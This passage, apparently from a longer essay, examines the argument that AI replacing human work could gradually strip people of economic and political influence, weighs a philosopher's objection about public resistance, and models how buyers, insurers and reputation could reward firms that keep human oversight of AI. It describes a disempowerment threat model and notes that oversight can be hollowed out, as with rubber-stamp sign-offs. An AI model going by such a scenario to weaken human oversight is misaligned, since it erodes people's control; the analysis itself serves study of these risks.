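Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think a more important, less visible reason is that these systems can't function without human work. US workers receive about 60% of national income and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, so an economy that neglected people would lose both its workforce and its customers. If AI does the work, wages stop being the main way people get money, and strikes lose their force.

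Competition speeds up the removal of people from automated processes. Firms that insist on strict human oversight lose to those that don't, and investors prefer businesses that can expand by copying software. Employers pay taxes and follow safety rules for workers but face few equivalent costs for AI. People who expect machines to take over an occupation stop training for it, which leaves fewer people able to do the work.

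Politics may not correct this. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies depends less on its citizens, while those companies can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. People might stay rich but have less and less say over what the economy produces or, worse, struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

Under the decision rule, no firm would count this harm to outsiders. If one of 10,000 firms removes its operators, it reduces the public's influence only slightly and the loss is spread across everybody, while the firm keeps the savings. Full liability for accidents wouldn't help, because the harm doesn't come from an accident.

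The reasoning is coherent, but its main steps are forecasts. The share of US income going to workers stayed near 60% for over a century, despite extensive automation. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines replaced narrow tasks and people could move into more complex ones, whereas AI may compete with people at nearly all cognitive work.

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that the scenario leaves out resistance. Jedlička argues that its feedback loops all reinforce the danger, although people have often changed the course of technologies by organising against them. On this view, the expectation of advanced AI could cause political upheaval before the technology arrives. AI's adoption might then stall, reverse or take different paths in different countries.

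Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it. They answer that economic pressure would also weaken the political and cultural means of resisting it. The disagreement is therefore about whether economic pressure or public resistance is stronger. Jedlička gives reasons to expect conflict but doesn't show that the public would win it.

Recent events offer some support to both. California took Waymo's cars off its freeways within a week of a dangerous incident, and Chinese regulators long required extra safety operators partly to protect taxi drivers' jobs. The EU, however, postponed its oversight rules amid talk of reducing burdens and protecting competitiveness. It also did so because standards were missing, so the delay is only weak evidence that competition weakens regulation.

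### When competition favours oversight

Buyers can reverse the incentive to remove operators in the two-firm game. Suppose customers who care about oversight would move business worth $3 million in profit from a firm without operators to one that has them. A firm that removes its operators while its competitor keeps them now earns $9 million instead of $12 million, less than the $10 million it earns by keeping them. If its competitor has removed its operators, the firm earns $9 million by keeping its own and $8 million by removing them. Keeping operators is then more profitable whatever the other firm does, as it would be in this example for any shift of more than $2 million in profit.

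This works only if buyers know which firms have effective oversight. A hospital that buys AI readings of scans can require by contract that a radiologist sign each one, but a supplier could comply by having a radiologist sign hundreds an hour. The hospital would do better to ask what share of planted errors the radiologists catch.

Insurance can also correct the chemical plant's calculation. Suppose the law requires the plant to insure against the full $50 million. The operator lowers the insurer's expected payments by $250,000 a year. If the insurer reduces the premium by that amount, the plant keeps the operator, even though it could never have paid for the accident on its own. If the insurer can't tell which plants have competent operators and charges every plant the same premium, the plant saves $100,000 by removing its operator. Insurers are likely to have this difficulty with new AI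 systems, which have no long record of claims.

Firms' concern for their reputation protects people best when failures are visible and the public can tell who caused them. A robotaxi carries its company's name, so the company has a strong reason to prevent crashes even where the law is weak. An investor who sold shares at an absurd price during the flash crash could not tell whose program was responsible. Drivers who pay too much for petrol may not realise they are overpaying, and if every nearby station uses similar software, they can't punish one by going to another.
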